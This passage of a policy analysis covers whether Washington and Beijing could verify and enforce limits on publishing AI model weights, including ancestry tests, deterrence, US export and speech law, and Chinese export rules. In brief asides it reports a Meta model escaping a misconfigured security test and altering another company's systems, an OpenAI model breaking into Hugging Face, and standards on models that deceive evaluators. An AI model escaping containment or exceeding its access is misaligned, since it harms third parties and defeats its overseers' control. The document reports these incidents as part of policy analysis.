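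Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat a simple comparison by rearranging its weights in a way that doesn't change what the model does. In 2025, Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford published tests that look for matching parts. Their basic test compared all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. A second version is designed to withstand deliberate disguise and changes to the model's structure. It traced parts of a small Llama model to the larger one Meta had cut them from. But its false-alarm rate is based on experiments, whereas the basic test's rate is mathematically guaranteed.

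These tests need both sets of weights. If an anonymous file resembles a closed Chinese model, American investigators have only the file, and Beijing may refuse to provide the model's weights. Developers could deposit sealed copies with a body that both governments trust. Or the comparison could run in a protected part of a chip that reveals only the result. Scher and Thiergart discuss using this kind of hardware to check that a developer has submitted the right model for testing. They doubt that current chips could keep out a determined state. In 2024, Nvidia's version also worked on only one chip at a time, and a model like Kimi K3 needs far more.

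If the closed model is available as a service, investigators can also ask both models the same questions and check whether their answers are more alike than those of unrelated models. Ivica Nikolić and colleagues tested this in 2025 on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. Of the models they flagged, 90 to 95 percent were derived from the suspected parent, and they found 80 to 90 percent of all derived models. That is good enough to start an investigation, but a government would want stronger evidence before imposing sanctions. The models were also far smaller than those an agreement would cover, and most of their makers had no reason to hide the models' origins.

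Unusual knowledge can be more convincing evidence of copying than general similarity. In 2024 a Chinese team accused Stanford students of copying its image-reading model. The Chinese team had used unpublished scans to teach its model to read ancient characters on bamboo strips. The students' model could read them too, and it made the same mistakes. The students apologised and withdrew their model. Developers could plant such evidence, for instance by training each customer's copy to give a secret answer to a secret question. If a copy leaked, they would know which customer had received it.

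Other disputes have not been clearly resolved. In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed that a Huawei model was derived from Alibaba's Qwen, citing a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in the two models' weights. Huawei denied it. Both models were public, so anyone could repeat the calculation, but specialists still had to judge whether such a correlation could arise by chance.

Ancestry tests are weakest against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a closed model's answers. The developer starts from random weights or another open model, so comparing its weights with the closed model's reveals no link. Similar answers are also weak evidence of copying, because many developers train on the same web pages, which now contain a lot of AI-written text. A closed developer can hide a statistical pattern in its model's answers and look for traces of it in the suspected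 copy. Researchers at Meta reported in 2024 that they could detect such traces when as little as 5 percent of an open model's fine-tuning text carried the pattern. This method works only if the closed developer marked the answers in advance, and rewriting them before training could weaken the pattern.

Even a perfect test would show only where a model came from, not whether it was released deliberately or stolen. A mark planted in the model could still narrow the list of suspects.

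### Private transfers

A developer can also give its weights to an army, a friendly government or a favoured company without publishing them. Kimi K3 fits on one hard drive, which does not give off the heat or use the electricity that might reveal a secret data centre. Unless someone talks or the recipient uses the model openly, other governments may never find out. A promise not to publish weights would still allow such transfers, and a promise that banned them would be harder to check than a training limit.

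Inspectors could try to keep the weights inside monitored data centres by limiting outgoing data. If a site sends customers a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, it sends out four megabytes of text a second. A thief who used 1 percent of that would need about 450 days to copy Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes. The limit would not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, so the site would also need guards and searches. Companies also usually run a model at several sites and need to copy the weights to each new one. A ban on private transfers would therefore need inspectors in the data centres, just as a training limit would.

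| | Training above the limit in secret | Publication | Private transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What others can observe | Chip purchases, buildings, electricity use, staff who talk | The files | Usually nothing, unless someone talks or the recipient reveals the model |
| How soon | Weeks to years, or never | Hours to days | Possibly never |
| Who can observe it | Inspectors, intelligence agencies, insiders | Anyone online | Insiders, intelligence agencies |
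| How deniable it is | Fairly, until inspectors check the work | Hardly, if the developer uses its own name; easily, if the upload is anonymous | Very |
| Whether the breach can be undone | Often, if inspectors stop the run or secure the weights before copies spread | No | Only if the recipient returns every copy |

The time inspectors have to respond to a violation also matters. If they discover a four-month training run after two months, they can switch off the chips, leaving the developer with only a half-trained model. Even after the run ends, the weights may still be in one building. Publishing the weights leaves inspectors no such time to intervene, because anyone can download them immediately.

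### What it takes to deter a breach

Suppose that a government gains *B* by breaking an agreement, that the other side catches it with probability *p*, and that it then suffers a sanction worth *S*. The expected punishment is *pS*, so a government that weighs only these costs will keep the agreement if

*pS* > *B*.

Suppose the benefit of cheating, *B*, is 10 in each case. If a developer publishes a model under its own name, the chance of detection, *p*, is close to 1, so a sanction slightly above 10 is enough to deter it. If the other side has an even chance of detecting secret training, *p* is 0.5, and the sanction must be above 20, about twice as large.

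For an anonymous release, *p* must include the chance of proving who was responsible. If everyone sees the files but investigators can identify the source in only 40 percent of cases, *p* falls to 0.4 and the sanction must exceed 25, which makes the release harder to deter than the secret training. Nobody has measured these probabilities, but a promise not to release weights loses its advantage whenever the chance of attribution is below one half.

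So far the calculation assumes that the cheater keeps its gain even if it is caught. That is true of a release, but inspectors who catch a training run early can take the gain away. The cheater then receives *B* only if it escapes detection, so it will keep the agreement if

*pS* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

When *p* is 0.5, a sanction above 10 is enough, the same as for an open release that is certain to be detected. Being able to stop a training run can therefore make up for a good deal of uncertainty about finding it, provided inspectors find it in time.

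Mistaken accusations also weaken deterrence. If a government has a 10 percent chance of being punished for a release it had nothing to do with, keeping its promise protects it less. Cheating raises its risk of punishment only from 10 to 40 percent, so the sanction has to exceed 10 ÷ 0.3, or about 33, to deter cheating. Unreliable ancestry tests could weaken deterrence in this way, as could a rule that punished governments for every theft.

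But a developer will usually gain less from an anonymous release than from one under its own name. Moonshot publishes models partly to win customers and attract staff, and it would lose most of those benefits by hiding its name. If the gain fell from 10 to 3, a sanction of 8 would be enough to deter it even with *p* at 0.4. Anonymity suits those who don't need the credit, such as a government that wants to destroy a rival's lead or an employee who believes that everyone should have the model. Sanctions between states might deter the government, but they would do little to deter the employee.

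## Could Washington stop American developers from releasing weights?

No federal law clearly allows the US government to stop an American company from publishing a model's weights. The Commerce Department could try to use export controls, as it did against two closed models in June 2026, but a court might overturn such an order. Officials spent much of the summer of 2026 arguing about a separate question, whether to bar Americans from using Chinese weights, and ended up restricting one Chinese company's products in part of the federal government.

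### Export controls

Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department can require a licence before goods, software or technology leave the country or reach a foreign national inside it. But the regulations don't apply to software or technology that is public, and posting a file on an open website makes it public. A developer can therefore post weights publicly without a licence, even if Commerce would require one to send the same file privately to a foreign customer.

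Commerce wrote this exclusion and could narrow it. Since 2020 it has made an exception for gun designs that a 3D printer can use directly, so anyone who wants to post one online needs a licence. It could add a similar exception for the weights of models above a certain capability, and could do so quickly because Congress has exempted export rules from the usual requirement to seek public comment.

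The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 required licences to export advanced chips and the non-public weights of certain advanced models, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training for weights, but it exempted published weights (Covington 2025). It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, so more closed models would have become exempt as open models improved. Tech Policy Press attributes the exemption for open weights to the impossibility of containing them after publication. That reason applies only to weights already in circulation, so it doesn't justify letting developers publish new ones without a licence.

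The Trump administration stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025 but did not formally rescind it, contrary to many accounts. Commerce had announced the rescission two days before companies had to comply, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It sent a formal replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Congress's audit office then found that Commerce should have submitted the May 2025 announcement to Congress (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)), and the law firm Pillsbury concluded that the rule was still legally in effect. This doesn't affect open weights today, but it would give Commerce an existing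 legal category to extend if it ever wanted to control them.

### The eighteen-day order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce used a faster tool by sending Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence. The letter covered any export or transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and did not detail the government's security concern. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it had switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

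Commerce had regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. A letter covering every foreigner was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Commerce soon allowed some trusted partners to use the models, and on 30 June it dropped the licence requirement (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported.

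The order had a weak legal basis. Export law restricts the "release" of technology to foreigners, but Fable's users see only its answers, never the weights or the code, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. Commerce also cited a provision about military intelligence users in a few named countries, but applied the order to all foreign nationals. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it. A company sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce gave way.

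An order against publishing weights would avoid the main objection. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) calls weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself. Suppose Meta announced that it would upload a model, and the Commerce Department sent it a letter forbidding the release the day before the upload. Meta could reply that the law exempts public files, but the file would not yet be public. No court has decided whether the exemption covers an AI model in that position. Meta would have to wait while its lawyers argued or risk criminal penalties. Congress has also removed most of the usual grounds for challenging export decisions in court, though not constitutional ones.

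But timing matters much more here than it did for Anthropic. Commerce stopped access to Fable after the launch and could have done so on any later day. A letter to Meta that arrived an hour after the upload would achieve almost nothing. The government would need advance notice of every important release, which American developers have no general duty to give.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Presidents have used it for most modern sanctions. But the 1988 Berman Amendment bars them from using the act to restrict the import or export of "informational materials", such as books, films and recordings, whatever the format. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked parts of Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok,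 largely because of this amendment.

The Treasury, which runs the sanctions, applies the exemption only to works that are already complete. Published weights may qualify even under this narrow reading, since the developer finishes the file before anyone downloads it. A chatbot service fits less well because it writes a new answer for each customer. The act might therefore give a president more power over closed services than over open weights, if courts accept that weights are informational. The exemption excludes some exports that other laws control to prevent the spread of weapons, and the government could argue that a model able to help with a biological weapon is one of them.

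### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment limits all these powers, including any that Congress might add. The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to post encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued to be able to publish a program he had written, as did Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post examples for his course.

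In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeal judges held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech. They struck down the licence system as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did, so the ruling is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may regulate what code does if its reasons are good enough. The court did not decide whether the encryption rules met that standard.

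Neither court considered weights like Kimi K3's. People can read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers that way. Weights are closer to object code, the form of a program that only machines use, which the *Bernstein* judges expressly excluded from their ruling. However, researchers study weights to find out how models work, and they share results by publishing altered versions. A table of measurements is speech even if people need a computer to make sense of it. A court could accept either argument.

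A court could avoid deciding whether the First Amendment protects the release of weights. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell, and upheld the law anyway. The justices asked whether the law served an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, and whether it burdened much more speech than that purpose required. A limit on releasing models that had given testers real help with a biological weapon would have a fair chance of passing this test. A ban on all open weights would probably fail, since most open models pose no such danger.

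Courts are also suspicious of licence systems that let an official refuse without clear criteria, a deadline or prompt review by a judge. A confidential letter with no explanation has all three defects. A law that named the tests, gave the government perhaps thirty days to decide and allowed a quick appeal would be much easier to defend.

The capability floor makes the government's case harder. If a Chinese model with the same ability is already public, an American developer can argue that keeping its model private protects nobody. In a similar case in 1979, a federal judge stopped a magazine called *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. An agreement with Beijing would help Washington in court, because a limit on both countries' developers might keep a dangerous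 ability from the public. The government's argument would weaken again if a French or Korean company published an equivalent model.

### Federal bills and state laws

Congress could give the government the power to stop releases, which it now lacks. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would come fairly close to doing so. Developers could not deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Under the bill, giving outsiders access to a model counts as deploying it, so the rule would cover publishing weights. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

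But a developer would only have to take part in the programme, not pass a test. The threshold is also well above the computation used to train DeepSeek V4-Pro or Mistral Large 4, so an American company could train and publish a model as large as either without taking part. Congress has not enacted the bill.

Another proposal, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI run a network of approved auditors, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. That essay goes further, proposing to keep any model off the American market until it passes tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Pillsbury reported that a bipartisan draft from June 2026 would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws.

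State laws don't bar releases either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The New York legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025, the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, dropped that ban and follows California's approach. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a similar ban.

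### What the executive branch has done

Federal policy has favoured open weights under both Biden and Trump. In July 2024, a Commerce Department agency advised the Biden administration to monitor the risks but advised against restricting publication yet. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for active support of open models, partly because they could become a worldwide standard. It described the choice between an open and a closed release as "fundamentally up to the developer".

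Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept to this line, although it dealt with the hacking ability of new models. It encourages developers to give the government early access, but expressly does not require a license or advance approval to develop or publish a model (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The signed order gave three agencies 60 days to devise a classified test of hacking ability and decide which scores would make a model a "covered frontier model" (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*).

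At a White House meeting on 4 August, officials told companies that the resulting review would exclude open-weight models. Reports of the meeting differ in emphasis. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for American companies' models, while The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* describes one for Chinese models. The headline *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) mentions neither country. Outsiders could not check these reports against the framework, because the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

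The government's AI risk review reportedly covers only closed models, even though a company cannot withdraw open weights once it has released them. Mark MacCarthy (2026) gives the example of Meta in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a misconfigured security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, so that version could go unreviewed.

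One defence of the exemption is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, but that is harder, and the company can close their accounts. A better answer is to test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, objected more broadly that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours, The Straits Times reported. That may be true of a fixed list of models, but less so of a rule that lets testers update their tests.

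### Barring Americans from Chinese weights

Washington could ban Chinese models without Beijing's consent. A ban would restrict what Americans download and use, but it would not stop Moonshot or DeepSeek from publishing weights or anyone else from using them.

The idea gained support after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. Officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied this, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought that, given the dates, Fable 5 had probably played no part, according to Just Security. Officials then suggested export controls, which were an odd choice because they apply to what leaves the country. They also suggested an emergency declaration under IEEPA, a ban in government systems, disclosure rules, warning letters and hostile hearings in Congress.

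In response, 179 AI companies signed a letter asking the government not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. They wanted American developers to keep access, with "proportionate safeguards", to models that the rest of the world already has. Many of them build products on these models, so they had money at stake as well as principles. Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted measures against distillation by Chinese companies, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with the open ones, so it also had a financial interest.

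A ban would face some of the same legal problems as a release limit. The Berman Amendment protects imports of informational materials as well as exports. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request foreign communist literature before the post office would deliver it. The government would do better to target companies that sell a service. In 2024, Commerce banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky under a separate set of rules on foreign technology. It could try the same with cloud companies that host Chinese models.

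It is doubtful that this would make Americans safer. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that a ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while attackers abroad would keep downloading the models. MacCarthy replies that an American ban could cover Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, which would drive the models underground, and that governments ban many things that criminals still obtain. His reply is convincing for ordinary business use but less so for attackers, who need only one copy and can get it from a Chinese site. Defenders would lose access first because they mostly obey the law.

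The federal government restricted DeepSeek only on its own computers. On 24 July the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, but the department did not make the order public until 19 October (MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*). He used a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. The order doesn't apply to the Pentagon's purchases or the intelligence agencies, though the Pentagon had started blocking DeepSeek in January 2025 (NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*). Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). A similar Senate bill would also cover only government use (Congress Docket's *A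 bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*).

The department's main reason was that DeepSeek stores users' data in China and could pass it to the authorities there. That concern applies to DeepSeek's own service. The analyst Kyle Miller told Nikkei Asia, in an article republished by KrASIA, that this "simply cannot happen" if someone runs a Chinese open model on their own machines. The order nevertheless covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek models, wherever they run. Agencies can request exceptions, and the department will review the order every year (ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*).

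Diplomacy may explain some of this restraint. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in August that both governments were reluctant to spoil the September summit, so Washington would probably hold back other measures. Meanwhile, sales of Chinese models continued. Amazon made Z.ai's GLM-5.3 generally available to its cloud customers in October, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which cited the developer.

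### Could a president keep a promise to Beijing?

A president could promise Xi in a single meeting to limit the release of model weights, but keeping the promise would require legal power over American companies. Whether the president has that power depends on the form of the agreement.

| Form | Approval it needs | Power to stop an American release | How a later president could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
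| Executive agreement | The president's alone | Only what existing laws already give | By withdrawing, on the first day in office |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress, in practice usually with 60 of 100 senators | Yes, within the First Amendment | By persuading Congress to repeal it, or by not enforcing it |
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators voting | Usually none until Congress also passes a law | In practice, by withdrawing without asking the Senate |

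An executive agreement would be the easiest option to sign but the least reliable. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a president cannot alone turn an international obligation into domestic law when the treaty behind it does not already have that effect. The president would have to rely on letters like the one to Anthropic, which Meta or a start-up such as Reflection AI could challenge in court. A treaty would carry more weight abroad, but it would still need a statute and could not override the First Amendment under *Reid v. Covert* (1957).

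A president might be able to hold back releases for a while without any law. Only a few American companies can publish a model near the frontier, and they want government contracts, export licences and friendly treatment, so most of them might agree to delay a release if the president asked. The June letter showed what could happen to a company that refused. But in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) a unanimous Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress speech. Voluntary restraint would also fail if one company, or one employee with access to the weights, decided to publish.

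The most dependable arrangement would be for Congress to pass a narrow statute before the agreement, letting Commerce stop the release of models that failed certain tests. The president could then promise Beijing to use it. Even this arrangement would depend on the president remaining willing to enforce the statute. Commerce stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in 2025, and that year Trump repeatedly declined to enforce the TikTok law, which Congress had passed with large majorities and the Supreme Court had upheld.

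There is little sign that Trump would ask for such a law. His order explicitly does not require approval before publication, his officials want American open models to compete with Chinese ones, and in Shenzhen he said he opposed any controls on the technology. A serious attack using an open model could change this quickly, as the discovery of Mythos's hacking ability changed his approach to closed models within two months.

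## Could Beijing stop Chinese developers from releasing weights?

Beijing could almost certainly stop a particular company from publishing a particular model, and would not need to win a court case first. But no Chinese rule in force at the beginning of December 2026 clearly forbids companies from putting weights online. In October the Commerce Ministry proposed export licences for the weights of the largest and best models, but companies that publish them openly would get the licences automatically.

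### Rules for services inside China

China's main binding rules on language models are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China. A company may have to pass a security assessment and register before it launches, and regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms. Poe Zhao, who analyses Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that simply releasing weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public.

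A laboratory that only uploaded weights to Hugging Face would therefore probably be outside the Measures, which contain no rule about weights. But Moonshot and DeepSeek also run chatbots for Chinese users, and regulators who disliked an upload could use the Measures against those chatbots.

### Export controls

The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology keep a list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. According to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*, the Commerce Ministry added software for personalised recommendations to the list in August 2020, three weeks after Trump ordered a ban on dealings with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. That gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm.

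On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities.

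According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no Chinese model has reached the computation threshold, and the largest training runs used about a fifth of it. Four models exceed the size threshold: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. A developer could stay under the size threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights, but that model might still meet the ranking test, which is very loose. The draft doesn't specify who does the ranking, and a high rank for safety, training efficiency or number of users could be enough, so the ministry would have wide discretion over which models to cover.

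It does not plan to use that discretion against open releases. In its published answers to reporters, the ministry said that companies open-sourcing a restricted AI technology would get an automatic licence, so they could go ahead almost as soon as they filed. Technology that is already public would need no licence, and neither would selling access to a model over the internet. Installing a restricted model abroad would count as an export. A company that delivered weights to one foreign bank could thus face a stricter review than a company that gave them to everybody, whereas a rule designed mainly to keep dangerous models from spreading would be stricter about the public release.

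The ministry's stated reasons include safety. It warned that non-state groups could use some of the listed technologies to attack critical infrastructure, and said that AI must stay under human control. But the same draft also covers solar panels, and ChinaTalk interprets the controls on large models as mainly meant to protect intellectual property. If that is right, Beijing might relax the rule for commercial reasons even if the models became more dangerous.

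An automatic licence would still help an agreement. The company would have to file before it uploaded the weights, which would give the ministry advance notice that Washington does not have. The ministry could also later replace automatic approval with a real review.

The automatic licence also applies only to restricted technologies. The draft would prohibit others outright, including AI-driven generation of malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure or defence systems, above certain thresholds. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, thinks a system's classification may depend partly on whether it is mainly intended for such uses, so it is unclear whether a general-purpose model with strong hacking ability would be prohibited. If it were, its developer could not legally publish the weights.

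The proposed controls are still a draft. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal on 3 December. The previous revision ran from 2 January to 15 July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. At the same pace, the new catalogue would arrive in late April 2027. ChinaTalk notes that a company with a very large model has a reason to publish it before the controls arrive, because they would not apply to a model that is already public.

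One part of the announcement is already binding. Since 16 October a company has had to register before transferring a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use there or letting a foreign owner take control of it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example. An open licence also permits foreigners to use the weights, so a public upload may also require registration, but the ministry hasn't said so. The registration form covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk takes as a possible reference to open-sourcing. Registration only informs the ministry, so a company that has registered doesn't have to wait for permission.

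China has a separate and tougher system for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Officials deciding on a licence must consider national security, obligations such as non-proliferation, and China's treaties and agreements, according to Orrick's *China Issues Regulation on Export Control of Dual Use Items* (2024). An agreement with Washington could therefore be a reason to refuse a licence. The Export Control Law also allows temporary controls of up to two years on items not yet on the control list.

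Model weights are not on the dual-use list, but the ministry can extend it quickly. On 30 November it explained new licence requirements, effective 29 December, for certain robots and their software, according to UA.News' *China to restrict robot exports from December 29* (2026). Beijing could probably require licences for selected models in about a month by the same route.

### Security law and informal pressure

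In July 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had spent a month talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to advanced models. The limits might cover both closed and open models, and perhaps only future ones. The sources did not know whether the limits would take effect. One source said officials had suggested making it an offence under national security law to steal or leak AI technology, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. Such an offence would apply to an employee who published a company's weights without permission. It would not stop a company from publishing its own weights, unless the government had first classified the model as secret.

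Beijing can often make companies comply without passing a new law. In November 2020, regulators halted the share listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. In 2021, they ordered Chinese app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi days after the company listed in New York. AI companies depend on officials for permission to list, for state customers and often for computing power. Moonshot is reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong, and defying a ministry now could put that listing at risk.

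Some companies already seem to be adjusting. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, 17 November) reports that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the draft caused the changes. Alibaba had already kept a flagship model closed earlier in the year, which Webster attributes to business reasons, since the company earns money from its own cloud service. It then resumed publishing weights with Qwen 3.8. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has said that models will soon be able to do real harm, so the company may have acted out of its own concern. American companies have also restricted their strongest hacking models, without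 any Chinese rule requiring it.

### Proposals that are not rules

Chinese legal scholars have suggested stricter systems than anything the government has adopted. Chen Bing of Nankai University presented one in May 2026 at a roundtable held by a court within the Supreme People's Court. It has three tiers, according to Cheung and Wang. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file paperwork. Frontier technology would go through export controls and a security assessment. Developers would generally not open-source core technology that affects national security, or would share it only within a tightly controlled group.

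Huang Li proposes a negative list in an academic journal article supported by a state research fund. The list would bar developers from publishing weights that someone could use to work out how to make a biological or chemical weapon, or to find weaknesses in computer systems. Read literally, the second category would cover most good programming models, since finding flaws is part of writing software.

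By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, was explaining the idea of tiers to a general audience. That may mean officials like the idea. But giving Chen a platform does not mean the Supreme People's Court adopted his scheme, and state funding does not make Huang's article government policy.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 has more official standing because a national standards committee, TC260, issued it. It covers models that deceive their evaluators, escape from test environments or improve themselves, and it recommends that developers check safety during training. But it is guidance, and Zhao notes that it gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to follow a model's training. In early November the state planning agency said it was speeding up work on safety standards for developers. Of the measures announced since August, only the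 registration requirement clearly binds a company that wants to send weights abroad.

### What Beijing would give up, and what might change its mind

Promising Washington to restrict open weights would hurt Beijing, because they help China cope with its shortage of chips. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors in May that China had 5 percent of America's computing power. When a Chinese company publishes a model, others can host and improve it on their own machines, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to it. Open weights also attract foreign customers who distrust Chinese services. A product director at Z.ai said of the American market that "people just don't accept your API", meaning a service run on the company's own servers.

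Chinese ministries, banks and the armed forces benefit as well, since they can run a model offline on confidential data. They could still do this under a release limit, because developers could give them the weights privately. The other benefits depend on having good open models, but not necessarily on publishing the most dangerous ones, so Beijing could accept a limit on those more easily than a general one.

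Xi has left room to either allow open-weight releases or restrict them. In his July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference, he called for encouraging "open source and openness", and many observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster notes that Xi then called for strengthening awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese policy documents regularly pair development with security, and Webster concludes that the leadership hasn't yet decided how to balance the two.

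He considers four developments that could lead to a clampdown. One is dissidents using open models against the Communist Party. He thinks this is unlikely, because anyone trying to reach many people in China has to use platforms that verify identities and monitor posts.

A cyberattack is a more plausible reason for Beijing to stop releases. Officials might decide that a new model put Chinese systems at risk, or worry that China would be blamed for a disaster a Chinese model caused abroad, much as it was over Covid. Critics could already point to DeepSeek. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used one of its models against organisations in 14 countries.

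Webster's next possibility is a demonstration that a model can help make a biological or chemical weapon, though that might lead only to stricter safeguards. The last is trouble at an American laboratory. Because Chinese open models trail the best American ones, Chinese officials may expect American developers to encounter new dangers first, leaving Beijing time to block the next Chinese release. So far, officials have not seen much need for caution. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, a month after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face.

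The weakness of this wait-and-see approach is that officials might have only four months to recognise the danger before a Chinese developer published a model that shared it. Issuing a new catalogue would take more than six months at last year's pace, although a telephone call would be much faster.

### Where an order would stop working

Beijing can order a few well-known companies to stop releasing weights, but it is less clear that it could stop every developer in the country. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that more than a dozen Chinese organisations release strong open models, including start-ups, university laboratories and large technology groups. Officials could call all of them to one meeting, but enforcing a limit would then require testers who could tell which new models exceeded it, and developers would know their models better than the testers did.

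Local governments might also be reluctant to restrict releases. Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang have each adopted policies to support open-source companies, according to the industry newspaper 中国电子报 (2026). Zhejiang is home to DeepSeek and Alibaba. Under existing rules, a company applies to its own province's commerce department for permission to export a restricted technology. Provincial officials would be very unlikely to defy the central leadership over a model it had named, but they could be lenient in borderline cases, where a local company claimed that its model was just below the limit.

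Chinese developers disagree about releasing weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, so a release limit would affect it little and hurt its competitors. Moonshot and DeepSeek have built their reputations on openness. A limit based on model size would also affect more companies over time. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

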